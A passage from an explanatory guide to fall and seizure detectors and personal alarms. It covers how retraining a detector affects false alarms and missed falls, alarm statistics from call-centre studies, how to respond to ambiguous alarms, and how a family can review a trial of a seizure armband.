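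The researchers added the users' false alarms and confirmed falls to the training data and gave the retrained version to the same ten people, who then averaged at most about two false alarms an hour at home. Eight people aged 60 to 92 then tested the detector, also for three hours a day. The four who used the original version had 15 to 21 false alarms a day, while the four who used the retrained version had two to four.

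None of these older people had supplied training data, so the improvement probably came from training the detector on a wider range of ordinary movement, not from learning one person's habits. The groups were tiny, but their results differed widely. Even the better version averaged 0.9 false alarms an hour, which would be about 11 in a 12-hour day. Seven of the eight people found it inconvenient to carry a phone at the hip.

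The experiment also shows how retraining can increase misses. When the researchers added all the ordinary movement that the ten users had recorded, the training data contained 650 falls and more than 23,000 other samples. The detector trained on this data was almost never wrong when it reported a fall, but it detected only 54% of the falls in the test. The version retrained only on false alarms and confirmed falls detected 93%. The test falls were simulated, so neither percentage measures how many real falls the detector would catch.

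Retraining at home could easily create the same imbalance, because one household collects many false alarms and very few falls. Wrong labels are another danger. If a man who has slipped and got up taps "no" to avoid worrying his daughter, the detector learns to ignore falls like that one. Before accepting a retrained version, the manufacturer should test it on recorded falls or seizures that were not used to train it.

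### Call centres and emergency services

A call centre can check an alarm by speaking to the wearer before sending anyone. In the Berlin study, staff logged 1,897 alarms from 147 people in a year. Half were accidental, and the device triggered 72% of these automatically. Another 12% were technical notices. Staff classed 55 alarms as emergencies, but only 22 of these, about one in 86 of all alarms, led to assistance or a hospital stay.

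People also set off accidental alarms by pressing the button. In *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses*, Janovský, Maška and Hána (2024) counted 4,409 alarms from 216 older Czechs over two years, or about ten per person per year, similar to the Berlin rate. Of these alarms, 55% were accidental and 17% needed action by the monitoring centre. Only 300 alarms came from the automatic fall detector, so most of the 2,438 accidental ones must have come from the button.

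Call centres can keep many of these alarms from reaching an ambulance service. *Personal alarm statistics in 2023* (2024), a summary by the British provider TakingCare of its own service, reports over 1.1 million alarm calls answered and over 49,900 emergencies resolved, or less than one emergency for every 20 calls. *Exploring patterns of personal alarm system use and impacts on outcomes* reports that an ambulance attended 44% of fall-related events in a programme with 42,180 clients in Victoria, Australia.

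Wang, Srikanth and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the economic benefit of the personal alarm and emergency response system*, estimated that the call centre's checks avoided about a third of ambulance attendances in the same programme. They compared the clients with a simulated group who called the emergency number instead, so the estimate depends on the model's assumptions. Two of the researchers also worked for the alarm service.

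These figures don't show that call centres make people safer. In Berlin, people with the system had about as many emergency contacts as similar people without it (rate ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.28). They also had no fewer hospital stays (rate ratio 1.23, interval 0.95 to 1.60). At least 61 participants fell during the year, but staff classed only 26 automatic alarms as emergencies, so many falls must have set off no automatic alarm or been put in another category.

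Some watches and phones call emergency services directly. Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* (2025) reports that dispatchers in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, received more than 300 accidental alerts from devices in one weekend in 2023. GovTech's *Children, Smartwatches Cause Most Accidental 911 Calls in Alabama* reports that the Morgan County centre had 19 accidental calls in one day. Officials there said the main cause was children playing with phones and another was the Apple Watch's fall detection.

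Euro Security's *Automatic emergency calls keep control centres on their toes* reports that, according to control centres in Bavaria, over 90% of automatic calls are false alarms. That figure includes calls from cars and does not count fall detectors separately. When asked how many emergency calls came from accidental telecare and fall alarms, the Scottish Ambulance Service replied in 2022 that it did not hold the information.

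Direct calls can also save lives. In one German case, an older man went into ventricular fibrillation and fell, and his smartwatch called the control centre. The dispatcher phoned his wife, who found him unresponsive, and an ambulance crew resuscitated him. But if a household can choose, sending the alarm first to a nearby relative or a call centre will waste fewer ambulance journeys. If a watch has already called by mistake, Apple advises staying on the line to tell the operator that nobody needs help, because otherwise the operator won't know whether someone does.

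### When the system cannot tell

Some alarms are neither clearly true nor clearly false. The most common problem for a call centre is a wearer who doesn't answer "Are you all right?" The person may be unconscious, or may have taken out a hearing aid or gone into the garden. The operator can't tell which, so they should treat silence as a possible emergency and usually call someone nearby next. In 12 of the 55 Berlin emergencies, staff informed a contact person, who reported that everything was fine.

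Movement is also poor evidence that someone is safe. If an Apple Watch detects movement after a hard fall, it waits for the wearer to respond. It calls emergency services automatically only if the wearer is still for about a minute and doesn't respond during a 30-second countdown. This avoids many unnecessary calls for people who have already got up. But a woman with a broken hip may spend an hour trying to crawl to the phone, and the watch could go that whole time without calling. Her family wouldn't know either, because the watch messages her emergency contacts only after an emergency call. For someone at risk of a long lie, a better rule is to call a relative if the wearer hasn't answered within a minute or two, whether or not they are moving.

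A fall alarm is correct even if the person gets up without help. If the log has only "true" and "false", the daughter may write "false" because nobody needed help, and the detector will look worse than it is. A third label, "fall, no help needed", keeps the record accurate and gives a doctor useful information. Janovský and colleagues recorded 124 incidents among the fall-related alarms and classed only 41 as serious or potentially dangerous. A person who says they are fine may get worse later, so someone should check on them again the same day.

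When the signal is lost, the system has no evidence of whether an event occurred. On night 17 of the girl's log, the armband stopped monitoring at 1 a.m. and her parents slept until breakfast, believing the silence meant she was well. The armband should send the receiver a short message every minute or so, and the receiver should give a separate warning when several in a row fail to arrive. If the parents' phone can also lose its connection, it needs to give its own warning.

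Such warnings can add to alarm fatigue. Waiting a few minutes for the connection to return will prevent many of them, but it leaves the person without protection during that time. The delays in the table are a reasonable starting point, and each household can adapt them.

| Situation | What the system should do first | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Possible tonic-clonic seizure | Alert the caregiver at once, without asking the wearer | Alert the deputy if nobody responds within a minute |
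| Possible fall, no movement | Sound a countdown of 20 to 30 seconds | Call a nearby responder or the call centre, then an ambulance if nobody can check |
| Possible fall, some movement | Ask whether the wearer needs help | Call a relative if there is no answer within two minutes |
| Wearer reports being fine | Cancel the alarm and record a possible fall | A relative checks again the same day |
| Signal lost for several minutes | Report that monitoring has stopped | Someone restores the connection or checks on the wearer |
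| Signal lost just after a hard impact | Treat it as a possible fall | Call the wearer, then a nearby responder |

In a care home, the alarm must go to someone on duty who can interrupt their work. Schoberer and Möhler stress that sensors don't replace nursing staff, because staff have to check the alarms. A home that wants to check alarms by camera needs to look at the law first. In Germany and Austria, video monitoring in a resident's room is allowed only in narrow circumstances, which include valid consent and the lack of a less intrusive alternative.

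### Keeping the device or sending it back

The last steps are to review the log and decide whether to keep the detector. The family can be more objective if it has set its limits before the trial. The American Epilepsy Society and its partners suggest reassessing after a trial period whether the benefits outweigh burdens such as lost sleep, discomfort and cost. M'Rabet and colleagues put the price of NightWatch at €1,800 and its expected life at five years, or €360 a year.

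The person wearing the device should have a say too. Schoberer and Möhler report that many care-home residents did not feel safer with sensor mats, and that some felt less independent. They also suggest that people may move less to avoid setting off an alarm. Fewer alarms could then mean that someone has stopped getting up, so the reviewer should ask about that directly.

Suppose the girl's parents had set three limits: no more than two false alarms a week, downtime below 5%, and someone at her bed within five minutes of every alarm. The armband gave 1.75 false alarms a week, which is within the limit, though the true rate could be as high as 3.6. Downtime was 5.7% (16 ÷ 280), and on night 19 it took six minutes to reach her. Both of these results miss the limits, but they have simple remedies. The parents can put the charger next to her toothbrush, move the receiver closer to her bed and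 have the alarm ring on both their phones. They would do better to keep the same threshold and extend the trial by four weeks than to raise the threshold.

If they keep the armband, a simpler log is enough after that. At the same rate, a year would bring about 91 false alarms (interval 73 to 112), which is precise enough to plan around. If the armband caught twelve seizures in a row, they would know only that its sensitivity is above about 78%. They should go back to the full log after a software update, a change of medication or a move to another bedroom, because any of these can change how often the armband sounds or how many seizures it misses.
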